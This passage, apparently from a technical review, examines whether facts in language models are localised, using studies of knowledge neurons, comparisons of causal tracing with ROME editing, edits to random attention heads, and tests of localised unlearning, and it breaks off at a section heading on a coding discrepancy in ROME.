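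To test whether the procedure finds anything specific to facts, Niu and colleagues applied it to sentences from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical feature. One pair is "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". BERT had to fill in "this", "that", "these" or "those". They ran the search on 283 combinations of determiner and noun, each placed in 1,000 sentences.

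Niu and colleagues found a plural neuron in layer 9 for every combination with "these" or "those", and a singular neuron in layer 10 for most combinations with "this" or "that". Neither neuron appeared in combinations with the opposite number. Choosing the singular neuron required some judgement, because a neuron in layer 11 appeared slightly more often, in 92% of the combinations with "this" and 90% of those with "that". They excluded it because it also appeared, strongly, in 3% of the combinations with "these", and because suppressing it didn't isolate grammatical number well.

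Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural determiners and raised that of most singular ones. The effect extended to words not included in the search, such as "several", "various" and "every". However, it rarely changed whether BERT chose the right determiner. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8% on the main set of sentences, and by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points on three similar sets.

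On average, editing the neurons roughly tripled the probability of "that" and cut the probability of "those" to 39% of its original value. Together, these changes made "that" about eight times as likely relative to "those", which is a shift of about 2.1 in the logit difference. A shift of that size reverses the model's choice only when "those" was originally less than eight times as likely as "that". Low flip rates are also to be expected when the selection rule keeps so few neurons.

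Because the count of neurons and the final share both depend on thresholds, Niu and colleagues devised a measure of localisation without any. They treat the attributions of all neurons on one prompt as a vector, scale each vector to length 1, and stack the vectors for n prompts into a matrix:

R² = (σ² − 1) / (n − 1)

Here σ is the largest singular value of the matrix. If every prompt has the same pattern of attributions, σ² = n and R² = 1. If the patterns have nothing in common, σ² = 1 and R² = 0. With two prompts, R² is the absolute cosine similarity between their attribution vectors.

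| Model | R² for determiners and nouns | R² for facts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.55 to 0.67 | 0.21 to 0.87 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.15 to 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.76 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.24 to 0.48 | 0.16 to 0.80 |

In BERT, the grammar scores fall within the range for facts, and Niu and colleagues conclude that grammar and facts are localised to a similar degree. The grammar scores also fall within the range for facts in LLaMA-2, but in GPT-2 every factual relation scores higher than every set of grammatical sentences.

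They also tested whether facts edited with ROME, a method that changes one fact through a small update to one MLP layer, behave like knowledge. To test symmetry, they changed the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome and checked whether the model then preferred "Canada" to "Italy" after "Rome is the capital of". To test synonyms, they changed a person's field from philosophy to linguistics and checked whether the model then preferred "linguist" to "philosopher".

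| Model | Edited relation | Edit succeeds on the original prompt | Edit passes the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Field of work | 99.82% | 52.35% (synonym) |
| GPT-2 XL | Capital (two datasets) | 96.37% and 99.79% | 23.71% and 25.17% (symmetry) |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Field of work | 100% | 58.36% (synonym) |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Capital (two datasets) | 100% and 100% | 33.40% and 33.64% (symmetry) |

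The synonym results are hard to reconcile with the edit having changed the model's stored knowledge of the person. The symmetry test is less conclusive, because a model could store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately. An edit to one would then leave the other unchanged even if both were well localised. The edit also does not involve Italy, so a model could give Rome as Canada's capital and still complete the reversed sentence with "Italy".

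### Are knowledge neurons specific to facts?

Niu and colleagues conclude that the knowledge neuron thesis is at best an oversimplification, and that MLP neurons store patterns of word use, not knowledge. The grammar neurons alone don't establish this, because a language model has to learn both facts and grammar, and some neurons could strongly affect facts while others strongly affect grammar. But the grammar neurons do undermine an argument for the thesis. Finding a handful of neurons for "Dublin" doesn't show that facts are stored in a special way if the same procedure also finds a handful for the choice between "that" and "those".

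Niu and colleagues also argue that the plural neuron tracks how often words occur together rather than a grammatical rule. Suppressing it lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually describes plural nouns but is correct in "scattered rioting". This argument works better for grammar than for facts, because a grammatical rule can conflict with word frequencies, but a model that connects the Eiffel Tower with Paris must have learned this from texts that mention them together.

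Finding the same neurons for unrelated facts would be stronger evidence against the thesis. Dai and colleagues found almost no overlap of this kind in BERT, but *Darkness Visible* (2026) found a great deal when it repeated their attribution method on 20 prompts with answers such as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". For each prompt, it selected the 20 neurons with the highest attributions from one layer of 3,072. Eight neurons were each selected for 16 to 19 of the prompts. Setting a prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points, whereas removing stored knowledge should have lowered it. The study concludes that these neurons control how information is routed and favour function words, and that the factual information arrives through attention.

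That increase is odd for neurons selected by integrated gradients, since a positive attribution should mean that a neuron makes the answer more likely. It could arise if the ranking used the attribution's absolute value, or if removing the neurons together had a different effect from removing them one at a time.

Four of the eight recurring neurons have the same numbers (1611, 2044, 2173 and 2910) as neurons that Niu and colleagues linked to gender or number agreement in layer 11 of GPT-2, which is also 3,072 neurons wide. Four matches are unlikely to be chance, so the search using facts and the search using grammar probably found some of the same neurons. The paraphrase filter wouldn't remove such neurons, because it discards neurons that respond to only some wordings of a fact and keeps those that matter on nearly every prompt.

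The zero baseline may be one reason general-purpose neurons score so highly. Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons for each question. Setting them to zero reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong options by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with values from other capital questions had no effect. Their activations hardly varied between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 compared with a typical size of 2.53.

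The model depended on these neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital. The usual checks didn't reveal this, since the neurons had more effect than the random control and their effects carried over to rephrased questions. Integrated gradients has the same weakness when its path starts at zero, because a neuron whose activation is always 2.5 is credited with the whole change from 0 to 2.5 on every prompt. Starting the path from the neuron's activation on another fact would remove this constant part.

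### Facts whose neurons change with the wording

The paraphrase filter assumes that different wordings of a fact use the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this assumption in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They used 27,610 facts from ParaRel, found neurons for each wording separately, and calculated a consistency score for each fact:

consistency = number of neurons found for more than one wording / number of neurons found for any wording

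They called a fact inconsistent if its score was below 0.1, which is a strict standard. If two wordings have four neurons each and share one, the score is 1/7, or 0.14, and the fact counts as consistent. They ran three attribution methods to check that the result didn't depend on one method. They also tried a second threshold, chosen for each model and method to separate the scores into two groups as cleanly as possible. The table shows the share of facts that all three methods classed as inconsistent.

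| Model | Threshold of 0.1 | Threshold chosen from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42% | 53% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 55% | 70% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 77% | 70% |

Inconsistent facts are common under either threshold. But inconsistency increases from LLaMA2 to LLaMA3 only under the fixed threshold, so these results don't show that newer models have less stable neurons. Chen and colleagues also report very significant differences in score between consistent and inconsistent facts, but splitting any set of scores at a threshold produces two groups with different averages, so these differences aren't evidence of two kinds of fact.

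A small change in a prompt's wording can change which knowledge neurons are found. Replacing "has" with "holds" left the neurons for "Suleiman I, who has the position of Shah" much the same, but produced a different set for "Christoph Ahlhaus, who has the position of mayor".

Some of this inconsistency could come from the cut-off for selecting neurons. If a neuron reaches 21% of the highest attribution with one wording and 19% with another, a 20% cut-off selects it only with the first wording. For LLaMA2-7B, the consistency score averages about 0.11 over all facts with the attribution method of Dai and colleagues. On the same dataset and model, the threshold-free measure, R², has a median of 0.44 over the relations that Niu and colleagues tested. The two measures have different scales, and neurons that respond to every prompt would raise R². Still, the overall patterns of attribution seem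 to have more in common than the lists of selected neurons suggest.

Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence by editing the neurons. They found the neurons for one wording, set the corresponding MLP weights to zero, and tested the model on that wording, on other wordings and on unrelated facts. They then repeated this with the neurons from all wordings combined. The table gives the results for LLaMA3-8B on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, so a large increase means general damage.

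| Facts | Neurons removed | Same wording | Other wordings | Unrelated facts | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | From one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | From one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent | From all wordings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | From all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent | Chosen for high and steady scores | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

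For inconsistent facts, removing the neurons found with one wording had almost no effect on the other wordings. Removing the neurons found with all wordings affected every wording but seriously damaged the rest of the model.

Chen and colleagues propose an alternative they call query localization, in which neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact, and attention selects which neurons a given query uses. To test the claim about attention, they weakened or strengthened the strongest attention scores. This changed the activations of the query's own neurons much more than those of random neurons or of neurons linked to other wordings. The result fits their proposal, but it also fits a simpler account in which the neurons respond to whatever information attention delivers. Weakening attention removes some of that information, so the neurons that were responding to it should change most.

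The last row of the table is evidence against the first part of the proposal. For that row, Chen and colleagues selected neurons using a score that rewards a high average across wordings and penalises variation. Removing these neurons affected the other wordings about as much as in consistent facts, with little damage elsewhere. Even facts classed as inconsistent therefore seem to have some neurons that matter for many wordings, which a search based on one wording at a time can miss. The results support a mixture of shared and wording-specific neurons better than a strict link between neurons and queries.

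Neurons for the subject of a prompt may be more stable than neurons for the answer. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* looked for neurons tied to a person, place or organisation, and found one for Barack Obama in layer 2 of Qwen2.5-7B that stayed the same under most changes of spelling and phrasing. It also found a single neuron for the FBI, whether the prompt used the full name or the acronym, and one for Paris in several languages. Results were much less consistent in other model families. A neuron for Paris can be stable even if the neurons for facts about Paris are not, because recognising the city is only one step in answering a question about it.

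### Using disagreement between languages

Different wordings can also lead a model to different answers. To locate knowledge, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, ask a model the same question in many languages and compare its internal activity when it answers correctly and when it doesn't. Both sets of runs come from ordinary prompts, so the comparison requires no noise or artificial replacement values.

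Bandarkar and colleagues studied two mixture-of-experts models, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 128 experts, and a router chooses eight for each token. The units of localisation are therefore experts, which are much larger than neurons. The questions came from three datasets with 12, 31 and 42 languages. For each question and language, Bandarkar and colleagues recorded the average weight the router gave each expert, and subtracted that expert's usual weight in the language. They then selected experts whose weights were higher in the languages where the model answered correctly.

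This procedure has thresholds of its own. Bandarkar and colleagues:

- excluded the first and last few layers;
- excluded experts that ranked among the top 1% on more than 5% of the questions in a dataset, to avoid general-purpose experts;
- required a statistically significant difference between the correct and incorrect languages;
- required a minimum difference in median weight, which they set separately for each model;
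- kept at most 25 experts per question.

The limit of 25 experts was reportedly unnecessary for most questions. But on questions about prehistory, the average was 24.0 experts in GLM and 22.8 in Qwen, so the limit must often have nearly determined the number, much as the range of two to five did for neurons.

The selected experts were tested by preventing the router from choosing them and asking the question again. Experts selected for a different question and random experts served as controls. The table shows the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

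| Deactivated experts | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Selected for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random, same number | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The comparison with another question's experts directly tests specificity, and the selected experts clearly pass. In GLM, deactivating an average of 20.4 out of 5,760 experts made about half of the correct answers wrong. For 69 of 381 questions, the model could no longer answer correctly in any language.

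The experts may still not store the fact. The recorded weights cover the whole sequence, including the model's answer, so some of the selected experts could help produce the words of the correct answer. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that an expert could support a step in retrieval without storing anything. When they encouraged the router to use the selected experts, the model's answers did not improve.

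They also compared translations with paraphrases, using 250 questions in 31 languages and in 11 English wordings. Deactivating the experts selected with English wordings made 34.5% of GLM's correct answers wrong, compared with 50.1% for those selected with translations. The figures for Qwen were 18.2% and 34.5%. Translations may work better partly because there were almost three times as many, which gives the statistical test more power. Even in English, Qwen answered 125 of the 250 questions correctly with some wordings and incorrectly with others. For such questions, a change in the neurons or experts may reflect a failure to recall the fact rather than a different route to the same answer.

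The method applies only to facts that a model gets right in some languages and wrong in others. These made up 482 of the 783 questions for GLM and 419 for Qwen. Each model got nearly all the other questions wrong in every language, because the datasets contain mainly obscure facts. A model would probably place the Eiffel Tower in Paris in every language, leaving no incorrect runs for comparison. Bandarkar and colleagues argue that such well-known facts are also likely to be stored redundantly, which would make them hard to locate by any method. Consistent with this, deactivating the selected experts was much less effective for questions that the model answered correctly in more than 80% of languages. The high success rates therefore apply to facts that the model barely knows, and may not extend to the famous landmarks and capitals used in most other localisation studies.

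## Editing facts as a test of where they are stored

Researchers often test a claim about where a model stores a fact by editing the fact at that location. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose an MLP layer, then rewrote facts there with ROME. A successful edit confirms the location only if the same edit would have failed elsewhere, and experiments since 2023 have found that edits elsewhere often work just as well.

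Many researchers also reason in the other direction, taking the site that tracing identifies as the best place to edit. In 2026, Kwon and colleagues edited the six neighbouring layers with the largest total effect, using causal tracing to justify the choice. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), a method for removing facts from a model, chooses the layers it changes by tracing 1,000 prompts.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

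In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best where tracing locates a fact. They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that the model completed correctly. For each fact, they corrupted the subject with noise, restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, and recorded the largest effect at any token position, divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted probabilities. They then used ROME to edit the same fact at each of nine layers separately.

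The rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores measure an edit's efficacy, generalisation and specificity, the three standard criteria. In the formulas, P is the probability of the new, false object before or after the edit.

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

neighbourhood score = 1 − |P after − P before| / (the larger of P before and 1 − P before)

The rewrite score is the gain on the edited prompt as a share of the largest possible gain. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts that keep the subject's name. The neighbourhood score equals 1 if the edit does not affect similar subjects.

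Suppose an edit makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and "Rome" had a probability of 0.02 on every prompt beforehand. If the probability rises to 0.95 on the edited prompt, the rewrite score is 0.93/0.98, or 0.95. If it rises to 0.70 on a paraphrase, the paraphrase score is 0.69. If it rises to 0.12 on a prompt about the Louvre, the neighbourhood score is 0.90.

The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and its rewrite score there was −0.13, and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. It should be positive if edits work best where tracing locates a fact.

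Hase and colleagues also used linear regression to predict the rewrite score across all layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the explained variance only to 94.8%.

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing too, but they averaged each over many facts before comparing them. The averages can agree even if tracing doesn't predict which layer is best for editing an individual fact. Suppose 60 facts have their tracing peak at layer 6 and 40 at layer 18, but all 100 are easiest to edit at layer 6. The average tracing curve and the average editing curve could then both peak at layer 6, even though 40 of the facts are easiest to edit far from their own tracing peak.

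In GPT-J, ROME and a related method, MEMIT, usually edit layers between 4 and 9, but for many facts tracing peaked at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME could still rewrite these facts at layer 6.

The positions of the peaks depend partly on the window, which is how many layers are restored at once. With a window of ten layers, the effect plotted at layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, while the effect at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. This makes layer 5 look more important than the layers below it. Hase and colleagues found that narrower windows moved many of the peaks towards the first and last layers.

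### Whether there was enough variation to explain

The rewrite score is a poor test of whether tracing predicts editing success, because nearly all the edits succeeded. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. The 94.7% therefore mostly reflects the difference between the last layer and the others. Scores varied so little among the other layers that even a perfect map of where the model stores each fact would have had little to predict.

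The other scores vary more within each layer. The table shows the share of variance in each score that the regressions explained for ROME edits.

| Score | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| Paraphrase | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| Neighbourhood | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Average of the three | 62.0% | 0.3% | 62.9% |

The paraphrase results largely refute the objection. The choice of layer left 72.1% of the variance in the paraphrase score unexplained, and adding tracing explained only 2.4 percentage points of that. Some of the rest must be unpredictable noise, but tracing had far more room to improve the prediction and still added little. For the average of the three scores, the correlation with tracing was slightly negative at most layers, so the little variance that tracing did explain doesn't favour editing at traced sites.

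The tracing effects may also have been noisy. Hase and colleagues counted a completion as correct if the right object appeared anywhere in the first 36 tokens, even if the model gave that object a very low probability as the next token. That probability was below 0.02 for 163 of the 652 facts, which left a very small gap to divide by when calculating the effect. However, the correlation at layer 6 was −0.006 with the original scores from Meng and colleagues, which don't use this division.

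These correlations compare different facts at the same layer, but someone editing a model has to choose between layers for the same fact. Some facts may be harder to edit at every layer, which could hide a relationship across layers for a single fact. A regression with a separate term for each fact would control for these differences in difficulty between facts.

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that, in most cases, editing one fixed layer for a whole dataset works about as well as editing the best layer for each fact. If so, even a perfect method for locating individual facts could hardly improve the choice of layer.

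The best fixed layer also depends on how success is measured. Hase and colleagues measured how much each edit disrupted the model's other descriptions of the subject, such as what kind of thing the Eiffel Tower is. Edits to later layers generally caused less disruption but scored worse on most other measures.

### Making the edit more like the trace

Editing differs from causal tracing in its task as well as its site. Tracing restores the right answer after the subject has been damaged, while an ordinary edit inserts a wrong answer on an undamaged prompt. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks, some closer to tracing. They used ROME, MEMIT, and ordinary fine-tuning of either one MLP layer or five neighbouring ones, with a limit on how much each weight could change.

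The last column of the table gives the increase in explained variance in the rewrite score when tracing results are used along with the layer, rather than the layer alone. The figure shown is the largest increase among the four editing methods.

| Task | Aim of the edit, for the Eiffel Tower | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual task) | Make "Rome" more likely | 0.2 points |
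| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Paris" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Paris" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make "Paris" more likely when the subject is noisy | 3.2 points |

Tracing added almost nothing for fact erasure, even though Hase and colleagues left out the 163 facts whose answers had a probability below 0.02. Erasure might seem the type of edit most likely to depend on where the model stores a fact, since it aims to remove the fact without adding another.

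Fact forcing with fine-tuning was the one case where tracing helped predict editing success. When five layers were fine-tuned, the choice of layer explained 63.4% of the variance in editing success, and adding tracing raised this to 66.6%. With one layer, tracing added 2.7 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant but too small to be useful, and choosing an early-to-middle layer for every fact still worked better than following the tracing results. Fact forcing also has no obvious practical use, because it trains a model to produce the correct fact when noise obscures the subject.

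Fact forcing differs from fact amplification only in using a noisy input. Hase and colleagues conclude that this noise, rather than the choice of answer or the direction of the change, produced the stronger relationship between tracing and editing. Tracing therefore predicts editing slightly better when both involve correcting for the same kind of noise.

They also repeated the analysis with other models, data and methods:

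- In GPT-2 XL, tracing again helped most with fact forcing, where it added about 2 points.
- On ZSRE, a dataset of questions, the choice of layer explained 79.5% of the variance in ROME's rewrite score and tracing alone explained 4.2%.
- A window of ten layers gave nearly the same results as a window of five. Measuring the tracing effect only at the last subject token also produced no positive correlation at any layer.
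- Setting MLP outputs to zero in the clean run, instead of restoring them in a noisy one, still gave correlations near zero.
- For 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, the choice of layer explained 92.7% of the variance, and adding tracing raised this to 92.9%.

The last check addresses the possibility that the model spreads every fact over so many layers that any edit reaches part of it. The zeroing check shows that the result doesn't depend entirely on noise. But none of these checks used token replacement or logit difference, both of which change the tracing map in GPT-2 XL. A map made with them might predict edit success better, although the zeroing result gives little reason to expect this.

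### Two ways to read the result

One interpretation is that causal tracing doesn't reveal where a model stores facts. If it did, we would expect it to help at least with erasing them.

Hase and colleagues prefer a second interpretation, that tracing measures where information about a fact is present while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing measures where changing the weights can change the answer. They suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some do, so an edit to one layer can override what others contribute. They find this surprising because later layers need the right input from earlier ones, and swapping layers badly damages a model.

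The experiments can't distinguish between these readings, because they compare tracing only with edit success. If tracing were perfectly accurate but ROME could override a fact from almost any layer, the correlation would still be near zero. The fact forcing result gives the second reading some support, since the relationship grew stronger when the two procedures became more alike. Tracing may also be more useful for choosing a token position than a layer. It drew attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens, but nobody had tested whether this holds for individual facts.

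A poor match between tracing and editing shows that one can't substitute for the other, but it doesn't by itself refute the tracing result.

### Editing random attention heads

A more direct test of the evidence from editing is to edit a random site and see whether that works too. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, did this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier study, they trained a probe on each head to distinguish truthful from false answers and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

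They first used the simple edit from the earlier study, which adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output. The vector points from the head's average activation on false answers towards its average on truthful ones. They compared editing the selected heads with editing 16 random sets of the same size, and scored the model's answers for truthfulness and informativeness. Editing the selected heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

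This may not be strong evidence that the selected heads are special, because the probes and the simple edit use the same activations. If a head's activations hardly differ between truthful and false answers, its probe will be inaccurate and its edit vector will be mostly noise. The edit could then fail at that head even if a better one would work.

Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of truthful and false answers to the same question. The trained edit worked about as well at the selected heads as fine-tuning the attention output weights throughout the model. It often worked just as well at the same random sets of heads that had done badly with the simple edit.

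Editing sixteen heads might give enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also trained edits for 24 random heads, one at a time. Five of these edits worked as well as fine-tuning throughout the model, and none of the five heads had a highly accurate probe. Five out of 24 is about 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 40%. If the sample is representative, the model has at least 90 heads that would work, so finding one of them would be weak evidence of where the model represents truthfulness.

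The edits were less local than the phrase "single head" suggests, because of how they worked:

change to the residual stream = (a · o) × W b

Here, o contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, W is the layer's output matrix, and a and b are trained vectors. Wang and Veitch restricted b to the chosen head but left a unrestricted. The edit therefore writes through one head, but its strength can depend on all 32. Editing at a random head may have worked partly because other heads in its layer carried useful information. Restricting a to the chosen head as well would test this.

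The target, truthfulness, was also much broader than a single fact. A model may become more truthful in many ways, such as by becoming more cautious or less inclined to repeat popular beliefs. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome has to change the answer about one landmark and leave the Louvre in Paris. Editing random heads might work less well on that task. The experiment therefore shows that successful edits can be misleading evidence, but not how often they are misleading in studies of individual facts.

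The probed heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the score depends on the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers. These heads may matter more for ranking given answers than for writing new ones.

### Why the random site must match

A successful edit is better evidence of where a fact is stored when the edit would rarely succeed at the wrong site. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model stores a fact in a particular layer. If an edit there succeeds 99% of the time when the layer stores the fact and 97% of the time when it doesn't, a success raises that probability only to 50.5%. If the 97% were instead 10%, a success would raise the probability to 91%.

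Editing random sites gives an estimate of the success rate at wrong sites, but the random sites must be the same size as the located one. An edit to 16 heads has more freedom than an edit to one, so a located site could have a higher success rate than a random one just because it is larger. The researcher also has to tune the edit separately for each site. In Wang and Veitch's first experiment, the random sets were the right size, but the editing method favoured the probed heads.

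Comparing a located site with an arbitrary fixed site is less informative. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by causal tracing with the last three layers in Gemma3. The traced layers were better by less than half a percentage point on the three standard criteria. On two further scores, they were 4.1 points better at generalising the edit and 2.4 points worse at keeping it local. Even a large advantage would not have shown that tracing found a special site, because the last layers may be a poor place to edit; ROME also did worst in the last layer of GPT-J.

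Some research outside factual recall uses better controls. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) compares updating selected weights with updating an equal number of random weights and with updating all weights, keeping the starting model, objective and training settings the same. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) finds that updating randomly chosen weights works better than updating weights chosen by their gradients when teaching a model new tasks without losing old ones.

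### Unlearning in known and random locations

Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. If a model stores a fact in a few weights, changing only those weights should remove the fact with less damage to the model's other knowledge. Testing this is difficult because a failure could mean that location doesn't matter or that the researcher found the wrong location.

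Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this ambiguity by choosing the location themselves. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct, and with TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. Their units were value vectors, the vectors that MLP neurons add to the residual stream. The experiment had three steps:

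1. They trained all of a model's weights on 90% of the questions, which the model would later have to remember.
2. They trained it on the other 10%, which it would later have to forget, while updating only a random tenth of its value vectors.
3. They made the model unlearn that 10% by changing either the same value vectors or an equal number of randomly chosen others.

They used four unlearning methods. WGA lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, NPO and DPO train the model to disprefer them, and RMU disrupts the model's internal activations on the unwanted questions. During unlearning, they measured how much of each set of answers they could still extract, and summarised the trade-off between forgetting and remembering as the area under a curve. A larger area is better, and each value is an average over five random seeds.

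| Method | Llama, known site | Llama, random site | OLMo2, known site | OLMo2, random site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The known site never beat the random one by more than 0.007. Lee and colleagues also compared how well the models had forgotten once their general performance had fallen to 95% of its original level. Across both measures, the known site did better in 9 of 16 comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. An experiment with five seeds can't rule out a small advantage, but these results make a large one unlikely.

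This is the strongest evidence against localised unlearning, because the test conditions favour localisation as much as possible. Existing methods must first find where the knowledge is stored. Lee and colleagues tested three of these methods on ordinarily trained versions of the two models, and random value vectors gave a better trade-off than those selected by any of the three. In OLMo2, random selection scored 0.582 and the best localisation method scored 0.542.

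They also tested whether the training objective explained the result. The objective in ordinary unlearning depends only on the model's output, so it might not make full use of the right location. They therefore trained the MLP outputs in each layer of the Llama model to match those of the model from step 1, which had never learned the unwanted answers. Changing the random value vectors reproduced these outputs about as well as changing the known ones. A model can apparently return to its earlier behaviour even if the same weights do not return to their earlier values.

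### When location seems to help

A model that has stopped giving an answer may easily recover it after further training. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on personal details of invented people. They confined the details to be forgotten to a known 15% of the weights eligible for this training. They then compared three existing unlearning methods with a simple one that could change only that 15%.

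None of the existing unlearning methods targeted the weights known to store the information. Boglioni and colleagues measured how well each method's changes distinguished weights inside the known location from those outside it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, while the method restricted to the known location scored 0.915. After unlearning with SimNPO, the model still predicted 17.7% of the tokens in the unwanted addresses correctly, compared with 1.6% after the restricted method.

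Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on other people's details to see whether the forgotten details would return. The models recovered fewer email addresses after the restricted method than after the others, but SimNPO did as well as the restricted method on phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. The larger model leaked no phone numbers after another method, MemFlex, even though MemFlex's changes were no better targeted than chance.

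They conclude that precise localisation makes unlearning more robust. But SimNPO and the restricted method also use different training objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location. It lacks a control that applies the restricted method to a random 15% of the weights. Lee and colleagues ran a control of this kind and found no advantage for the known location, but they did not test whether further training would bring the answers back.

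*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) tries to remove hazardous knowledge, measured by the WMDP benchmark, by intervening on a small number of modules. It compares modules selected by their causal effects with random sets of equal size. Intervening on the selected modules reduced the model's accuracy more. The gap is likely to narrow as the number of modules grows, because a larger random set is more likely to include some that matter. Both sets received the same intervention, so the result supports the claim that the selected modules have a stronger causal effect. An intervention designed for the random modules might still have worked as well, as it did for Wang and Veitch.

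Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that locating a fact helps in editing it. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, they edited facts in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and separated the MLP layers that look up information about a subject from the later components that extract the answer. They expected that changing the later components would block only one route to the answer, so other prompts could still retrieve the information.

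For facts about athletes, they identified the lookup layers as those where probes for the athlete's sport rapidly became more accurate. They then trained the models to forget which athletes play basketball. The table shows how often the models still gave the right sport, so lower is better.

| Components changed | Original prompt | Multiple-choice prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLP layers | 0.2% | 11.0% |
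| Selected by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| All components | 0.0% | 19.6% |

The lookup layers clearly did best on the multiple-choice prompt, which the training had not used. But the random components are a weak control, because unlearning with them failed even on the original prompt, which suggests that the training itself went badly. Guo and colleagues report that the best learning rate depends strongly on which components they train, yet they trained the random components at the rate tuned for causal tracing.

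Guo and colleagues also tested random MLP layers, using the settings tuned for the lookup layers. The lookup layers again did better on multiple-choice prompts, with a larger advantage on CounterFact than on sports. They also retrained the edited models on half of the forgotten athletes. Models edited in the lookup layers recovered about 20% of the other half, while models edited in components chosen by causal tracing recovered up to 63%. The random layers were competitive with the lookup layers on this test, so avoiding the components chosen by causal tracing may have mattered more than finding the lookup layers.

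The results from Guo and Lee may be compatible because they concern different units. Lee and colleagues compared value vectors known to store the facts with randomly chosen ones. Both sets were scattered across the whole model, so they probably played similar roles. Guo and colleagues compared whole layers, which can differ in what they do. An edit may work better in an early layer because later layers can use the changed information in many kinds of prompt, regardless of which weights in that layer stored the fact. One could separate the effect of the layer from the effect of storage by storing facts in known weights within the lookup layers, then comparing unlearning in those weights with unlearning in an equal number of other weights in the same layers.

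## A coding discrepancy in the ROME editing method

Many of the editing experiments in the previous section used ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced alongside causal tracing. In 2024, two research groups found that ROME's code didn't match the formula in the paper. The difference hardly affected most edits, but for a few facts a single edit ruined the model.

### How ROME writes a fact

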